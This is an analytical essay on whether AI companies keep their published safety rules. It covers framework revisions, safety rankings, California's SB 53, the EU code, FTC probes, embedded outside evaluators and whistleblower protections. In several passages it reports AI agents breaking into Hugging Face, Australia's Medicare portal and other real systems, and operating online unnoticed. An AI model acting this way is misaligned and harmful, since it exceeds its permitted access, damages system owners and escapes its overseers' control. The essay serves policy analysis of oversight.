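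Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices.

Companies did fairly well at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They did much worse at looking for dangers that nobody had thought of. Nine scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10%. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, although the companies have the excuse that nobody yet knows what would work.

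Like the scores for the 2023 White House commitments, these scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the low totals are less alarming than they look. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. This was disclosed in the study but is still a reason to be cautious about that ranking. Stelling and colleagues updated their report in March 2026 but kept Anthropic's score for version 2.2, so its 34% doesn't reflect the removal of its promise to stop.

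The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas of safety. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies, and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, weighting the indicators as they thought right, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a C− in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

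The reviewers called the retreat from promises to pause a "moving goalpost" that had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes beyond Anthropic's text, which still requires the company to argue that the benefits of a release justify its risks.

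The institute also campaigns to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI. The reviewers are independent experts, but several have strong public views, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that an earlier edition of the index and a set of SaferAI ratings did not account for all of the company's safety work. This is a fair complaint about any score based mainly on public documents, but Google could answer much of it by publishing more.

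Because the two assessments used quite different methods, their agreement is more informative than either set of grades. Both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, and both found that even the best frameworks leave the important decisions to the company.

### Is it a breach to change a rule before it applies?

Anthropic changed its policy openly, explained why and followed its own amendment procedure. It had always called the policy a living document, and the change did not violate its terms. It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its word, because people had understood the policy as a promise about what Anthropic would do when stopping became expensive.

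| Change | Reason the company gave | Had the rule started to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a competitor clause (April 2025) | A rival might release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No |
| Anthropic drops sophisticated insiders from Level 3 security (May 2025) | They add little to the risks at that level | It took effect the same month |
| xAI removes thresholds from its draft (August 2025) | No clear reason | A released model had already passed them |
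| Google DeepMind loosens its thresholds (September 2025) | No clear reason | Hard for outsiders to tell |
| Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone (February 2026) | Ambiguous tests, slow governments and the danger of helping careless rivals | Not according to Anthropic, though its models had approached some thresholds |

One reason to revise the rules is that nobody knew much in 2023, when AI models were mostly chatbots and the companies had to guess which abilities would matter and how to test for them. It would be foolish to keep following a bad guess. Another reason is that if only one company stops development, that might make things worse. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models.

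Honesty counts in favour of revision as well. If Anthropic expected not to stop, it was better to admit this in February than to keep the promise on its website and break it later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* makes this argument, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change to excuse weakening their own promises without adding anything in return.

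**The case against** is that a rule a company drops as soon as it becomes burdensome was never much of a commitment. Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model that needed protection from the best state hackers unless that protection was adequate. Providing it may be impossible for one company, as Anthropic says, but Anthropic could always have kept its promise by stopping. It had come to think that stopping would have greater downsides and achieve less.

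Unlike NIH, which relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as the evidence became more reassuring, Anthropic relaxed its rule after losing its best argument that its models posed little biological risk. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals pressed ahead, "has not yet arisen".

The argument about rivals is still serious and could be correct, but any company can use it at any time, because there will nearly always be a less careful competitor. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have made the same argument then. A company that found the argument convincing should have written the exception clearly into the promise from the start.

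It is probably fairest to say that in version 3.0 Anthropic did not breach its policy but did withdraw a promise that others had reason to rely on. That is much better than quietly removing a threshold after a model has passed it, and Anthropic deserves credit for explaining itself. The difference matters less for predicting what companies will do, because in both cases the rule was gone by the time it might have stopped a model.

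Anthropic also seems to have lost little by withdrawing the promise. It drew criticism but still came first in the institute's index five months later. Its decision in November to delay training its next model shows that it can hold back without a rule requiring it to, but without such a rule it can also stop holding back whenever it chooses.

A common standard would weaken the argument about rivals, since no company would have to stop alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards among the leading developers. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

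### How professions and academies change their codes

Professions and scientific bodies also revise their codes without being accused of breaching them. ALLEA issued new versions of its European code in 2017 and 2023 after consulting research organisations. At the American Medical Association, a council on ethics drafts changes and an assembly of delegates votes on them. HHS published a draft revision of the American rules on research misconduct in October 2023, took public comments and issued the final version in September 2024.

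These bodies can also act in their members' interests. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had used its code to stop members from competing on price. But the scientists who wanted to make NIH's recombinant DNA rules voluntary had to persuade an advisory committee, which voted to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Individual professionals can't rewrite the rules they are judged by. A surgeon under investigation can't change the standard of care, and a scientist accused of falsifying data before 2026 is normally judged under the old misconduct rule, even though a newer one exists. But an AI company can write a safety rule, be the only party bound by it, and decide whether it applies.

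Anthropic has moved slightly away from this. Its board must consult the trust before approving changes to the policy, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But the trust can't veto amendments, and Anthropic doesn't have to consult the public or give notice. It only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker rule and release a model under it on the same day.

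## What could make a published rule binding

An AI company is more likely to keep a safety rule if somebody will probably notice a breach and the company would face serious consequences for it. Laws mostly make the consequences more serious, while outside evaluators, and employees who are free to speak, mostly make it more likely that somebody notices.

### California holds companies to their frameworks

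SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also take in more than $500 million a year. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists four duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

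California's law also turns a large developer's voluntary promise into a legal duty by requiring it to follow the framework it has published, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company still writes the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves developers to design their own safety practices because they have much of the technical expertise, and lets government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

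Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework whenever it likes. It then has 30 days to publish a significant change and the reasons for it, so the law would not stop a developer from weakening a rule just before a release that would have broken it.

The law does make it riskier to leave a promise in place and ignore it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before 2026, a missing document like this would have embarrassed the company at most, but now California's attorney general can take it to court.

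California's AI safety law was tougher before the legislature amended it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology companies lobbied to weaken it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

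Because of this narrower definition, SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to toughen the law, which it had opposed.

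In California, the public may never hear of an incident that a company has to report, because the Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. There is a case for the exemption, since a report could describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, but it means customers and journalists can't add to the penalty.

The only known enforcement in California so far has been investigations. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Bonta also enforces California's other laws, so he can investigate incidents that SB 53 does not cover.

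### The European code

The EU has gone further in specifying what the rules must contain. Its AI Act puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, and a code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter agree to write a safety framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and report on each model before releasing it. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

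OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signers.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to Meta even though it refused to sign. A company that signs can show that it complies with the act by following the code, while one that refuses has to prove it another way and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a signer's commitments into account when setting fines. The EU now treats its disinformation code in much the same way.

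Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $40 billion a year, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. If that company could gain $500 million by skipping safety tests, the expected fine would exceed the gain once the chance of detection passed about 42%, whereas California's maximum penalty would be smaller than the gain even if detection were certain.

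The Commission may never fine anyone that much. Its powers are only four months old, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When a broken promise deceives customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any American company that deceives consumers, even without a law about AI. A company that publicly promises one thing and does another may be deceiving consumers. This is how the agency came to police privacy policies, which most companies had no legal duty to write.

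The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often as part of a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy. The order required outside assessments of its privacy practices for 20 years. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order.

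The Facebook case also shows that outside assessments can be unreliable. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively in a period when Facebook already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data.

AI companies now face similar scrutiny. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed an inquiry begun that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant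 costs and force it to change how it designs its models. But a subpoena only seeks evidence, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has been shown to have deceived anyone.

Deception law applies more easily to some safety promises than to others. The agency has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. A false claim that a chatbot keeps conversations private would clearly qualify. It would be harder to argue that people chose a chatbot because its maker had promised to test whether it could help a terrorist.

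Since the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has controlled the FTC, so a company may put more effort into pleasing the White House than into keeping its promises.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

A large fine does little good if nobody discovers the breach. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do the embedded evaluation itself, but its point is good.

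Companies also controlled what evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

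Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The nonprofit Transluce, one of the evaluators, likewise wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

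| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Continuing | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus talks with researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| **What the company can remove** | Only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and any result about a model used only inside OpenAI |
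| **What the evaluator can say about removals** | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table, because the Hugging Face hack happened before release. Transluce can still give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also report publicly which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

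Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes another unusual limit on Apollo. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

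Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks it has fallen well short of Altman's pledge. He suspects that Goodfire's part is closer to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may come closer to meeting the pledge.

### What METR found at Anthropic

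METR's reviews give readers an outsider's assessment of a company's evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They published the review five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but had done the work under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the review.

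Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reason will get weaker as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

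METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

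In November, METR published the results of a study with much deeper access. It again thought that the risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This finding is useful because Anthropic otherwise decides for itself whether it has crossed its thresholds.

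Readers can't check METR's reasoning, though. For this study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers go faster, which is sensible, since a safety review that sped up Anthropic's rivals would partly defeat its own purpose. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

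Outside access can also help a company find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company might not have found the fourth case so soon if it hadn't been preparing to share its records with METR.

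### Guests of the company

The bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. An accountant with strong social ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies. It also acknowledges that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

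METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs access to do its work still has a reason not to offend the companies that grant it.

METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, as Gyges says, but it can still act as a check. It has published criticisms that Anthropic would surely have preferred to avoid, and expelling it now would be an obvious warning sign. The check would be much stronger if a law required developers to admit evaluators chosen by someone else. FINRA's examiners have a similar right to see brokers' records, but the AI companies' planned standards body so far has no such right.

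There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators have to use their judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the field can't develop good standards if that judgement stays opaque. Removing METR's best evidence therefore does more harm than it first appears, since other researchers can't learn from that evidence or challenge it.

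### Staff who can speak

Employees can notice things that no evaluator has asked to see, as the staff of Theranos did. But they have a lot to lose by speaking up. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from telling anyone it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

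Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. He said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Piper's story, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal.

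SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Luskin (2025) credits the law with recognising that staff need secure channels and regular reminders of their rights, but thinks its protections are inadequate.

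The protection's main weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who discovers a dangerous result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers illegal conduct. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments like these left the protections weaker than they look.

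SB 53 also sets a high bar for what counts as a danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee feared only that an agent might break into another company's computers, that risk could easily fall below the threshold.

Raising concerns inside a company isn't enough if nobody acts on them. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed safety warnings before the hacks of 2026. An anonymous channel would not have helped, because the executives had already heard the warnings. It might have helped if the warnings had also gone to the board or to a regulator with the power to ask what the company was doing about them.

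### Three months of silence about Medicare

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

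SB 53 probably wouldn't have brought earlier disclosure. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so OpenAI had no clear duty to report the breach, and any report would have gone confidentially to an office in California. The EU code is closer to what Australia needed, because it requires signers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it. But they report to the AI Office in Brussels, which isn't responsible for warning the Australian government, and a breach with minor effects might not count as serious. Consumer law wouldn't have done much to force disclosure either, since OpenAI could stay silent without making a false statement to its customers.

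A whistleblower could have told Australia at once, but only if somebody at OpenAI knew. SB 53 might not have protected that person, because it covers reports to American authorities about much larger dangers.

Quite possibly, nobody knew about the Medicare breach in June. Сизов links to two TechCrunch reports from September about OpenAI agents that had been active on the internet without the company's knowledge. If the breach also went unnoticed, neither a reporting deadline nor a braver employee would have helped, because someone would have had to search the agent's records. Outside access is therefore the most likely of the three remedies to have brought earlier disclosure, judging by how Anthropic found its fourth break-in.

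The evaluators would still have needed a way to tell Australia. Transluce, for instance, can take its findings to OpenAI's board committee but lists no right to warn a victim. The best remedy would combine regular outside searches with a legal duty to notify a system's owner within days of discovering that a company's model has entered it.

### Promising less

A company that can be punished for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. If the Midas Project is right about OpenAI's missing risk assessments, for example, OpenAI could respond by publishing them or by deleting its commitment to do so. The online platforms cut their commitments as the EU's disinformation code gained legal weight.

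AI companies have also been lowering their commitments, though not necessarily because of SB 53. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of weapon from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The article also found that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports.

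This is a serious objection to a law like SB 53, which enforces whatever a company writes. It is weaker against the EU's AI Act, which sets duties that a company can't edit. California could get some of the same benefit by requiring developers to announce a weaker rule several months before using it. They could still promise less, but they would have to do so before they knew which model the old rule would have stopped.

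### Laws that arrive late

SB 53 had been in force for only about six months when the Hugging Face hack exposed the gap in its definition of an incident. Legislators had imagined thefts of model weights and mass casualties, but the first serious cases were break-ins that injured nobody. Such mistakes stem from a dilemma Ziosi describes, in which rules that come too early may lock in bad policies, but waiting for better evidence leaves people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to help by making companies produce that evidence, so a narrow definition of a reportable incident both frees the company from reporting and leaves the state with less to learn from.

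Some duties go out of date more slowly than others. A threshold based on computing power may need revising every year or two as training methods improve. A developer's duty to tell people that its AI has broken into their computers would have made sense in 2023, and it doesn't depend on how the model was trained or what new abilities it gains.
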